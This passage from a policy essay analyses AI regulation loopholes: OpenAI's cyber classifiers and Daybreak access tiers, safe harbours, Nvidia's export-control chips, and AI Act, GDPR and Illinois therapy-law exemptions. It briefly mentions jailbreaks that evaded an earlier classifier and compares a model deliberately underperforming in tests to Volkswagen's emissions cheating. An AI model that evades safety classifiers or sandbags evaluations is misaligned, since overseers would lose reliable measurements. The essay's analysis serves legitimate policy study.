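The directive applies to products marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union corrected this date in May 2026, so the new rules cover a product launched on 9 December, although Eversheds Sutherland and Jones Day both describe the rules as starting after 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but Jones Day warns that a substantial modification or update could bring one under the new rules. This could matter for AI products that developers update often.

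Member states had until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many were behind. On 3 November, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished, with 12 other countries under way and 13, including France and Spain, reporting no significant progress. The count left out Germany, which had published its Act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). German courts can also order third parties, such as suppliers, to disclose evidence, but only a defendant's failure to comply leads to a presumption of a defect. Matheson reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although the government department responsible said it would meet the deadline. Claimants in late countries may have to rely on older national law for a while.

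### How OpenAI rerouted cyber requests

OpenAI's cyber safeguards apply a presumption before any harm occurs, and a user can partly overturn it by proving who they are. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for coding agents. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having High cyber capability, a level defined by the ability to remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but could not rule it out.

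The safeguards used a fast classifier to pick out content about cybersecurity, then a slower model to classify whether that content was harmful or carried a high risk of misuse. OpenAI sent some of the high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model.

OpenAI tested the slower model on difficult examples that experts had labelled. It caught 77.8% of the prompts it should have flagged, with a precision of 37.1%, and 88.8% of the responses, with a precision of 24.1%. These figures do not measure its performance in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose borderline cases and jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. Precision in live traffic could be lower because harmful requests would be rarer, or higher because harmless ones would be easier to recognise.

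37.1% is also not a suitable value for p in the decision rule, because OpenAI, like Anthropic, judged flags by whether the content fell within the scope of its rule. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to find weaknesses in its systems by attacking them, will produce restricted content all day without intending harm.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warned that the system might occasionally flag legitimate work, or even work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI expected the measures to affect a very small portion of traffic, but gave no count of wrongly flagged users. As with Fable 5, that portion could still include a large share of specialists' work.

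People whose accounts OpenAI had restricted could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI also planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests. This would lower C considerably, because a harmless user flagged by mistake would lose one answer instead of losing access to the model until they verified their identity.

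### Who gets access now

The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products. On 10 August 2026, OpenAI added two tiers, Blue and Red, and announced stronger measures to keep unauthorised users out, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). By the end of November, OpenAI offered the access shown below, where "reduced" means that approved users meet fewer refusals but some safeguards remain.

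| Models | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models such as GPT-5.5 | Standard safeguards | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard, but reduced for Blue users in an organisation with Red approval | Reduced |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced |
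| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, with separate approval |

The newer general models and the specialised cyber models require the higher tier, which makes sense if their misuse would do more harm. Both tiers need OpenAI's approval, and Red is open only to organisations, with a few exceptions. Users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass the access on to customers. The looser safeguards are off by default, so an approved user also has to turn them on for the request.

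According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. These conditions exclude some harmless people. Support staff can't override a failed identity check, so someone who can't pass it has no way in practice to rebut the presumption. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. OpenAI removed access from some Blue users after discovering a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would get their access back.

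### What verification proves

An identity check shows who the user is, and a security key makes it harder for someone else to use the account, but neither shows what the user will do. OpenAI gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone fixing the code or planning to attack it. A verified name does not show that the code belongs to the person asking.

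Verification can still lower the probability of harm if wrongdoers are less willing or able to complete it than other users. Suppose the earlier classifier's 9,999 harmless flags and 95 harmful ones all come from different users. Half of the harmless users verify, but only one wrongdoer in 20 does. Among verified users, p falls to about 0.095%, just under the 0.1% threshold, so the developer should lift the restriction. Among unverified users, p rises to about 1.8%, although nearly all of these users are harmless people who could not or would not verify. If wrongdoers verified as readily as everyone else, p would not change for either group.

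A verified user also has more to lose, because OpenAI knows whom to ban and can more easily recognise them if they sign up again. But OpenAI acknowledges that a bad actor might pass the vetting, its identity-checking supplier might make mistakes, and banned users might return under new identities. It therefore keeps monitoring verified users and may withdraw access from those who frequently seek harmful help.

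The lawnmower's manufacturer rebutted the presumption with evidence about the mower itself. A verified user has only given evidence of who they are, but the question is what they will do with the answer. A more relevant check would require penetration testers to prove that they control the target, for example by placing a particular file on the server. This would work well for people testing their own systems, but not for researchers looking for flaws in widely used software that someone else wrote.

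## Testing whether an exemption can be adopted cheaply

Placing a file on a server is easy for the server's owner and usually hard for an attacker, so requiring it separates the two fairly well. Many exemptions don't separate people this way. If a wrongdoer can meet the conditions as easily as anyone else, harmful conduct can continue under an exemption that seemed sensible when it was written.

### Why companies move into an exemption

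A company that faces a new rule can comply, or it can change its conduct so that an exemption applies. If it cares only about cost, it will choose whichever is cheaper. Let K be the cost of complying and S the switching cost, which includes fees, engineering work and any sales or performance that the company gives up. The company moves into the exemption when

S < K

This condition doesn't depend on the harm that the company's product does, so the company would make a move that meets it whether or not the move reduces harm.

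*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the European Union's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and increase development costs by up to 17%. These costs, together with the Act's heavy fines, give companies good reason to obey its wording in the cheapest way they can.

Switching also carries a legal risk, because a court may reject the company's reading of the exemption. Suppose the change costs €20,000 and brings a 4% chance of a €10 million fine. The expected cost is then €420,000, so a company that could comply for €400,000 would do better to comply. But vague wording that creates this risk also deters harmless companies that the rule-maker meant to exempt.

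Anyone drafting or judging an exemption can test it with three questions:

- What is the cheapest change that would qualify?
- How much harm would that change remove?
- Who would make it?

People who write exemptions should look for the least effort that satisfies the wording, but they tend to picture a typical deserving case. Suppose a rule exempts AI systems whose decisions a person approves. The drafter may imagine a trained reviewer with time to study each case and authority to overrule the software, but the easiest way to qualify is to have an employee click "approve" several hundred times a day. The rule-maker should estimate how much harm that employee's approvals would remove and compare it with the harm that full compliance would have removed.

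An exemption is meant for harmless parties, and it works as intended if only they use it. The rule-maker therefore needs to estimate how many harmful parties could switch to the exempt category for less than the cost of complying with the rule.

### A worked example

Suppose a rule covers 1,000 systems that sort job applications. Of these, 300 are harmless, and the other 700 each do 10 units of harm by wrongly rejecting people. Complying means testing and correcting a system, which costs €400,000 and removes 80% of any harm it does. A system is exempt if a person approves each of its decisions. Adding this approval step costs €20,000 and removes 10% of any harm. The numbers are invented except the compliance cost, which matches the highest estimate for the AI Act.

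Without an exemption, all 700 harmful systems comply. Each would cause 10 units of harm and complying prevents 80% of that, so the rule prevents 5,600 units. Now suppose the exemption exists and 630 of the systems switch. The other 70 still comply because they make decisions too quickly for a person to approve, and slowing them down would cost more than €400,000. Switching prevents 1 unit per system and complying prevents 8, so the rule now prevents 630 + 560, or 1,190 units, about 79% less than without the exemption.

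However, the exemption saves money for companies with harmless systems. If the 300 harmless systems already have a person approving decisions, the companies avoid spending €400,000 per system on tests that would have prevented no harm, a total saving of €120 million. If qualifying for the exemption cost €20,000 per system, the saving would be €114 million.

The exemption therefore saves harmless companies €120 million but gives up 4,410 units of prevented harm, a saving of about €27,200 per unit given up. If preventing a unit of harm is worth more than that, the exemption seems to lose more than it saves.

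But the 630 companies that switch also save €380,000 each, or €239.4 million in all. If the rule-maker counts these savings, the break-even value rises to about €81,500 a unit. Some people would refuse to count money that a company saves by continuing to harm applicants. Others would reply that compliance uses staff and equipment whoever pays for it. A rule-maker can publish both break-even values so that readers can see how much this choice changes the result.

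| Harmful systems that switch | Harm prevented (units) | Saved by harmless companies | Saved by companies that switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,600 | €120 million | €0 |
| 100 | 4,900 | €120 million | €38 million |
| 350 | 3,150 | €120 million | €133 million |
| 630 | 1,190 | €120 million | €239.4 million |

Each system that switches reduces prevention by 7 units. If none switch, the exemption saves €120 million without reducing prevention, so debate over an exemption like this one should mostly be about how many harmful systems would take it up.

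A low switching cost does not by itself make an exemption a loophole. If human approval removed 70% of the harm instead of 10%, the rule would still prevent 4,970 units of harm after the same 630 switches, only 630 fewer than with no exemption. Human approval would be a good substitute for compliance at a twentieth of the cost.

### Drawing the line where it is hard to cross

Tax officials have long dealt with people who rearrange their affairs to fall on the lower-taxed side of a legal line. *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law* (Weisbach, 1999) argues that officials should choose the line based on how people will respond to it, rather than by searching for the true meaning of words such as "corporation".

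His main example is the American distinction between corporations, whose profits the government taxes twice, and partnerships, whose profits it taxes once. Officials used to tell them apart with a test of four factors, including whether the business had central management and an unlimited life. Companies could arrange these factors almost at will. For instance, a business did not count as having an unlimited life if the death or departure of a member would dissolve it, but the members could agree to keep it going indefinitely and still have it taxed as a partnership. Together, companies spent a great deal on lawyers and accountants to make such changes, and the government collected no corporate tax from those that succeeded.

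In 1996 the US Treasury dropped the four factors. Roughly speaking, a business now counted as a corporation if the public could trade its shares. A company that needs to raise money from the public can't easily give up public trading, so fewer companies would reorganise to avoid the tax.

Weisbach argues that most tax lines cut through a continuous range of similar transactions. His *An Efficiency Analysis of the Line Drawing in the Tax Law* (2000) notes that policymakers can often move a line but usually can't abolish it. Wherever they put it, some transactions just inside will have close substitutes just outside. As a starting point, he recommends that officials treat a transaction like its closest substitute, so that people gain little by switching between them.

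Weisbach also offers a simple way to detect a bad line: dividing the revenue it would raise if nobody changed their behaviour by the revenue it actually raises. In his example, there are ten businesses, each of which would owe $100 as a corporation. A line at public trading collects $500. Adding the four factors would raise another $500 if nobody reacted, but it raises only $100 more because companies reorganise. The ratio is five, and Weisbach would keep the four factors only if other taxes did no better.

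We can adapt this ratio to harm. In the job applications example, the rule would prevent 5,600 units of harm if no harmful system switched, but it actually prevents 1,190, so the ratio is about 4.7. A ratio near one would mean that switching had little effect on the harm prevented.

Weisbach argues that the line that is hardest to cross is not always the best one. Suppose one company would spend $99 to avoid a tax line drawn at public trading, while four companies would spend $20 each to avoid the four-factor test. The four-factor test would waste less in total, $80 rather than $99, even though more companies would avoid it, and it would also raise more revenue.

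Weisbach's argument needs a further change before it fits rules about harm. He calls many tax lines "meaningless distinctions" because nothing important separates the transactions on either side, so any change of behaviour to avoid the line is a waste. A rule against harm exists to change behaviour, and it has succeeded if companies respond by adopting a safe design. Such a rule needs to keep close substitutes that do similar harm on the same side of the line. A system that rejects job applicants by itself and one whose recommendations an employee nearly always accepts are such substitutes, so an exemption that separates them will probably fail.

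### How a safe harbour attracts conduct

Many exemptions are safe harbours, rules under which conduct that fits a particular description counts as complying with the law. Susan Morse's *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (2016) contrasts these with sure shipwrecks, rules under which particular conduct always counts as a violation. According to a blog note on her argument, *convergence versus bunching* (2015), the two kinds of rule create different incentives.

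*Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025), from the University of Texas School of Law, gives the example of a government that tells lobbyists it won't question them for spending up to $10 on food and drink for an official. Lobbyists will then tend to spend exactly $10. Those who would have spent $15 will spend less, but those who would have spent $4 may spend more. If the rule instead only made spending over $10 illegal and left smaller sums to a vague standard, the first group would have the same reason to spend less, but the second would have no reason to spend more, because $10 would be no safer than $4.

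A safe harbour can therefore lead people who were behaving well to behave worse. If a law accepted 20 hours of safety testing as sufficient, a developer that had planned 100 hours might cut its programme to 20. Anyone estimating who would change their behaviour to qualify for an exemption should include these people, as well as wrongdoers trying to avoid the rule.

The article also describes a case in which the easiest way to qualify was harmful. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that their special education numbers would not raise an audit flag if no more than 8.5% of their students were in special education. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. The figures alone don't prove that the policy caused the drop, but chance is an unlikely explanation for a share so close to the target. Exceeding 8.5% was never illegal, but districts could lower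 their audit risk by putting fewer children in special education, whether or not the children left out needed it. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand.

American colleges reacted similarly to a safe harbour on sex discrimination in sport. A college qualified if its proportions of male and female athletes were close to those of its student body. Some colleges added places for women, as the government hoped, but others cut men's teams. They tended to cut sports such as wrestling and gymnastics, which had fewer powerful supporters than football.

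*The Truth About Safe Harbors* (Morse, 2025) argues that people outside a safe harbour are especially likely to suffer when an intermediary applies it. Employers who check new staff through the US government's E-Verify database avoid penalties if a worker later proves ineligible. Some may refuse to hire anyone the database fails to confirm, including people whose names are misspelled, although the law lets applicants prove their status in other ways. The same could happen if an AI developer offered lighter checks to companies whose users had verified their identities. A company might turn away all unverified users because handling them separately would cost more.

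### Three ways to avoid the AI Act

Yew and colleagues search the AI Act for weaknesses the way a security tester searches software. They use the word "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, and that costs less than complying. They sort the possible forms of avoision by which part of the Act a company is trying to escape.

| Move | Predicted response to the AI Act | Parallel from elsewhere |
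|---|---|---|
| Out of the law's scope | Put a person between the AI's advice and the decision, then argue that the system is not autonomous | When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals instead |
| Into an exemption | Organise commercial work as research | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption |
| Into a lighter category | Present an education system as a general-purpose model | Microsoft argued that a school, and not Microsoft, had to tell students about their data |

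These moves could save a company different amounts. Moving outside the Act's scope frees it from all the Act's duties, qualifying for an exemption removes some or all of them, and reaching a lighter category only reduces them. The rule-maker should expect companies to spend more on a move that would save them more.

Placing a person over an AI system, so that the system only advises, shows how the three questions apply. The change may need only one extra employee, and it may remove little harm, because people often rely too heavily on AI advice and pass on its mistakes. Yew and colleagues point out that precautions against this over-reliance would not be compulsory if the Act no longer covered the system. Many companies could make the change. However, the Act's definition of an AI system includes those that generate recommendations, so a court might well decide that such a system is still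 an AI system. That legal risk would make the change much less attractive.

Most of the AI Act examples are predictions of this kind. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they found little record of companies avoiding the Act in practice, and that courts had not yet interpreted it. The older cases show that companies do respond in these ways, but some of their attempts failed. Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply because the relevant conduct took place on remote servers, and a court refused to dismiss the case. Yew and colleagues also compare a model that deliberately underperforms in tests to Volkswagen's cars, which reduced their emissions only during testing. The comparison fits badly because Volkswagen broke the law, and their definition excludes such evasion.

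Yew and colleagues concede that loopholes can lead to innovations that benefit society, and one of their examples may qualify. Under European data protection law, a company may escape some duties by processing personal data on users' own devices instead of collecting it. If the company then holds less information that it could leak or misuse, it has reduced the harm the law was meant to prevent. Each move on Yew and colleagues' list therefore needs testing, because a company may avoid a rule without making anyone worse off.

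### The chip that Nvidia slowed down

US export controls are an observed case. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it met thresholds for both processing performance and interconnect speed, which is how fast a chip can exchange data with others. The interconnect threshold was 600 gigabytes per second. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results, so interconnect speed was a plausible proxy for a chip's usefulness in training.

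Because the rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, a manufacturer could escape it by reducing either number. The A100 from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had an interconnect speed of exactly 600. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering China the A800, with the same processing performance but an interconnect speed of 400. In 2023 it followed with the H800, a version of its more powerful H100 with a slower interconnect.

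The easiest qualifying change was therefore to slow the links between chips and leave the processor's performance alone. This seems to have removed little of the capability that worried the US government. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips. Its engineers had to work around the slower links, but they still produced one of China's leading models. Whereas 630 separate decisions weakened the rule in the job application example, Nvidia supplied so much of the chip market that its decision alone largely determined what Chinese buyers could get.

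In October 2023 the Bureau stopped using interconnect speed as a criterion and relied instead on total processing performance and on performance density, which relates performance to the area of the chip. The new rule covered the A800 and H800, and manufacturers now had to give up much more to avoid it. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 on the Bureau's performance measure, just below a threshold of 2,400 and only about 15% of the H100's score. This change fits Weisbach's argument well, because a manufacturer loses more by cutting processing performance than by cutting link speed. But the H20 had more memory than the H100 and faster access to it, which matters a great deal for running a model after training.

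The government closed that gap in April 2025 by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This made interconnect speed a criterion again less than two years after the Bureau had dropped it. The government then moved towards allowing sales. In July 2025 Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences for the H20, and in December President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip.

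In January 2026 the Bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse licence applications for the H200 and other chips below certain limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. It now judges these applications case by case, subject to conditions. The H200 scores more than six times as high as the H20 on the Bureau's performance measure. The government had changed its mind about which chips China should be able to buy, so Nvidia did not have to weaken the H200 to fit under a threshold.

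## Exemptions and thresholds in AI legislation

Nvidia had to alter a chip to get under the export thresholds. A company can sometimes escape an AI law by changing much less, for example by rewriting the description of what its software does.

### Redescribing the task

The AI Act presumes that a system is high-risk if its provider, usually the company that developed it, intends it for a use listed in Annex III. These uses fall into eight areas and include selecting job applicants and deciding who receives public benefits. A high-risk system is still allowed, but its provider must make sure that it works accurately and must reduce its risks to people's health, safety and rights.

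Article 6(3) exempts a system that fits any of four descriptions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of systems that fit each description and systems that don't.

| Condition | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" to an official |
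| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Pointing out contradictions in finished work | Producing a substantially different decision |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistency | Working out criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| It performs a preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending what to decide in a particular case |

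The justification for the exemption is that a system fitting one of these descriptions typically has no material influence on the decision. The description is therefore a proxy for harmlessness, just as the listed use is a proxy for harm. The provider does not have to show separately that its system is safe. The Commission accepts that some risk may remain, but wants providers to read the conditions narrowly.

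Suppose a company sells software that scores each job applicant out of 100. Calling the score "preparatory" would not exempt the software, because the Commission regards scoring as an evaluation. But the company could remove the score and have the software turn each CV into a spreadsheet row, with columns for years of experience and highest qualification. A recital of the Act lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. A recruiter with 2,000 applicants might then sort the rows by experience and read the top 50 CVs. If the software had misread a foreign degree or maternity leave, the recruiter might never open that applicant's CV.

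This change would remove some harm, because the recruiter would choose what counts. But the company would no longer have to test how accurately the software reads CVs. The change would need little engineering work, though customers might pay less for a spreadsheet than for a ranking. An authority could object that a table made for sorting applicants still influences who gets the job.

The best defence of Article 6(3) is that the list in Annex III is very broad. Without an exemption, a program that marks duplicate documents in a visa file could be subject to the same requirements as one that judges whether the applicant is lying. The Commission would exempt the first program as long as it does not hide documents, rank them by value or comment on the applicant's credibility.

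### The limits on redescription

The strongest safeguard is that a system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it fits one of the four descriptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. In an example from the European Commission, a system that checks hiring decisions for departures from company policy might qualify for the exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A customs system that assesses the risk of a shipment from its route and contents does not profile anyone.

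This safeguard is hard to avoid without making the product less valuable. A company that sells rankings of job applicants would have to stop evaluating the applicants, and that evaluation is what its customers pay for. The spreadsheet falls outside the safeguard only because it leaves the evaluation to the recruiter.

Under the draft, a provider also cannot split a high-risk system into modules and exempt each one, because the European Commission would assess them together if their joint output materially influences a decision. The same applies to AI agents that work together. A sentence in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses is insufficient if the provider's examples or marketing effectively promote those uses.

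These guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called the guidelines a draft on 12 November. The Commission also has the power to change the four conditions, so it could respond if companies found an easy way to meet one of them.

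The 2026 amendment to the Act, known as the AI Omnibus, created another opportunity for companies to redescribe their systems. In products such as lifts and medical devices, an AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component, but a system used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as one. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position paper by a network of digital rights groups and its allies, warns that companies could present systems that seriously affect workers as tools for optimisation. However, a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety. Redescribing a system does not change what happens when it fails, so this limit should work fairly well against physical dangers, but it does much less about surveillance or an exhausting pace of work.

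### The fight over registration

Providers decide for themselves whether Article 6(3) applies. Before selling a system, they must write an assessment explaining the system's intended purpose, which condition it meets and why it does not profile people. An authority can demand the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

The original Act also required providers to register exempt systems in a public database. The Commission proposed abolishing this requirement in the Omnibus, as part of a package it presented as simplification. Industry argues that these systems are not legally high-risk, and that registering a program that finds duplicate files takes staff time without making anyone safer, especially as the provider must keep a written assessment anyway. For a small company with many such programs, the cost could make a useful exemption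 less worthwhile.

EDRi and its allies called the proposed deletion one of the most dangerous parts of the package. They objected that a company with an interest in avoiding the rules would exempt itself and leave almost no public trace. An authority's power to demand the assessment would also be much less useful if the authority did not know which companies had written one.

The Council and the European Parliament kept the registration requirement but weakened it. According to EDRi, the public entry no longer has to give the provider's reasons for claiming the exemption or list the countries where the system is on the market. EDRi still considers this a loss because outsiders will find it harder to track a system across countries or judge whether its provider classified it correctly.

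The part that survived is the more important one for regulators, because an official can use the entry to find a provider and then demand the full assessment. A rejected job applicant or a researcher cannot demand it. The European Commission also encourages companies that buy AI systems to check the database, but an entry without reasons gives a buyer little basis for judging the seller's claim. Omitting the reasons seems to save industry little, since the provider has to write them down anyway. Some providers may have legitimate secrets to protect, but a brief public summary could usually leave these out.

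The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also postponed the high-risk duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that they will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. EDRi points out that this rewards providers for launching early. A provider might find it cheaper to launch a month earlier than to redescribe the product, but would then have to avoid major redesigns. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

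Providers also can't yet tell exactly what compliance will cost. The Act presumes that a high-risk system complies if it follows certain official technical standards. But an October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one of these standards had appeared and the others were still in development. This uncertainty gives a cautious provider another reason to look for an exemption.

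### Adding a human

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

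Article 22 uses the absence of a human as its proxy, so adding one is an easy way to avoid the rule. A lender could have an employee approve whatever its software recommends. An employee who approves 400 loan decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is long enough to read a score but not a set of bank statements. The software's errors would mostly remain. Applicants could also be worse off, because the lender would now argue that a human had already decided and that they had no right under Article 22 to a second human decision.

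The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR has a good justification. Nearly every large organisation uses software to help make decisions, and without that word the rule could cover a loan officer who checks a spreadsheet. A human reviewer with enough time may also notice something the software cannot, such as a hospital stay that explains a missed payment. The GDPR's other duties, including those on accuracy and access to personal data, still apply when Article 22 does not.

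European data protection authorities anticipated nominal review. Under their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture. This standard is sensible but difficult to enforce from outside. A reviewer who overturns only one recommendation in 500 may be approving recommendations without thought, or the software may rarely be wrong.

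The Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). Lenders use SCHUFA's scores, which predict how likely someone is to repay a debt. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had produced her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but refused to disclose the weightings, which it considered a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

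If the Court had accepted this, Article 22 would have protected her very little. SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision, and the lender could have said that an employee made it. The lender also would not have known how the score worked. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all applications for consumer loans. The Court of Justice said it was concerned that a narrower reading would let companies circumvent Article 22.

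After this ruling, having an employee at the lender approve each decision does not protect SCHUFA if the lender's decisions closely follow the score. The rule now depends on how much the score influences the decision, which is much more closely related to the harm than whether a person approved it. Whether New York City's hiring law applies also depends on how much weight an employer gives to the software.

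However, the Court did not say how much reliance on a score counts as strong. A lender that combines the score with its own check of income and spending can more easily argue that it does not draw strongly on the score, even if the score usually determines the decision. The ruling concerned a score that one company sent to another. Its reasoning probably extends to a bank that calculates its own scores, but the Court did not have to decide that.

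Yew and colleagues predicted that companies would try to avoid regulation by putting a person between the AI's advice and the decision. This tactic is much less effective under the AI Act than under Article 22 of the GDPR. According to the European Commission, human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so a provider cannot escape the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve the result. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory, and high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. Annex III lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, so a scoring company may eventually have duties under the AI Act even where Article 22 does not apply.

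Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending it in a separate package, often called the Data Omnibus. The proposal would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision, but it would keep the word "solely". In June 2026 EDRi was still discussing the Data Omnibus as a proposal, so anyone applying Article 22 should check its current wording.

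The change would let more companies automate openly, so they would have less use for nominal reviewers. Some applicants might benefit, because an openly automated decision comes with a right to human intervention. But companies that now employ careful reviewers would also have less reason to keep them, and people often don't use a right of appeal that they have to invoke themselves.

### Relabelling the product

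Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025) restricts a class of output directly. It prohibits anyone from providing or advertising therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. The Act defines therapy by its purpose, as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

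The Act exempts religious counselling and peer support. It also exempts publicly available self-help and educational material, as long as the material does not "purport to offer therapy or psychotherapy services". A chatbot could not easily qualify under the first two exemptions, because the Act defines religious counselling as the work of clergy and other religious leaders, and peer support as the work of people who have experienced mental illness or recovered from substance use. The self-help exemption is much easier to meet because it depends partly on what the seller claims.

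Suppose a company sells an app called AI Therapist. To comply, it would need licensed professionals to conduct the sessions, which would probably destroy its business model. Instead, in perhaps a few days, it could rename the app Mood Coach, remove the word "treatment" from its advertising and add a notice that the app does not provide therapy. Users would still receive the same replies, including any dangerous advice to someone in a crisis.

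The new name could still prevent some harm. Someone who thinks an app provides therapy may put off seeing a psychologist, and an accurate description makes that mistake less likely if users notice and believe it. A notice on the first screen may do little for a person who has talked to the app every night for months.

The relabelling might also fail in law. The exemption covers "materials" and "resources", which normally mean things like a workbook or a recorded lecture. A conversation that responds to one person's distress looks more like a service, and the Act's definition of therapy covers any service meant to improve mental health, whatever it is called. The company could reply that its app is an interactive workbook. The Act doesn't define "materials" or "resources", so the outcome depends largely on how the state's regulator and the courts interpret them.

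A general-purpose chatbot may not even need a new label to fall outside the Act. Its developer can plausibly say that it is a tool for answering questions, not a service for improving mental health, even though many users ask it about depression. The Act therefore affects companies that openly advertise to people in distress much more than it affects a chatbot that gives similar answers to far more users.

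Under the Act, a psychologist may use AI for records and appointments, but may not let it detect emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes offering empathy or reassurance to someone in distress. So a psychologist may not offer clients a chatbot that comforts them between sessions, even if the psychologist reads every conversation. A company with no psychologist might offer the same chatbot to the public as self-help. If professional supervision makes these products safer, the Act encourages the more dangerous, unsupervised version.

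The exemption is still hard to do without, because "improve an individual's mental health" could describe a book on grief, a meditation recording or a school's leaflet on exam stress. Requiring a licensed professional for each of these would deprive people of cheap help, including some who cannot afford a therapist. The legislature also said it wanted to respect individual choice and access to support in the community.

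Apart from defining therapy by its purpose, the Act relies mainly on the regulator's power to investigate any suspected violation and set the penalty according to the harm. But the Act does not define what counts as one violation. The maximum penalty would be $10 million if each of 1,000 users counted separately, but $10,000 if the app counted once, and a successful company might treat that as a minor expense. To discourage relabelling, the regulator could give little weight to the notice and judge what an app "purports" to offer from its marketing and design as a whole, as the European Commission does with intended purpose.

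### Staying under a number

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), about 20 models appeared to be above the threshold by the end of 2024.

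A developer can rebut the presumption under Article 52 of the Act. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model stays in the stricter category. Once the Commission has formally designated a model, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

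The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As those improve, a model trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations falls further behind them, and its developer should find it easier to rebut the presumption that it has such capabilities. The developer of a narrow scientific model might also have a good case if the model took a great deal of computation to train but could do little outside its field.

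The developer of a harmless model above the threshold knows that it is above and has a strong incentive to present evidence that it is harmless, but the developer of a dangerous model below the threshold has no duty to notify anybody. As an important safeguard, the Commission can designate such a model once somebody has discovered it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria for designation include test results and the number of users.

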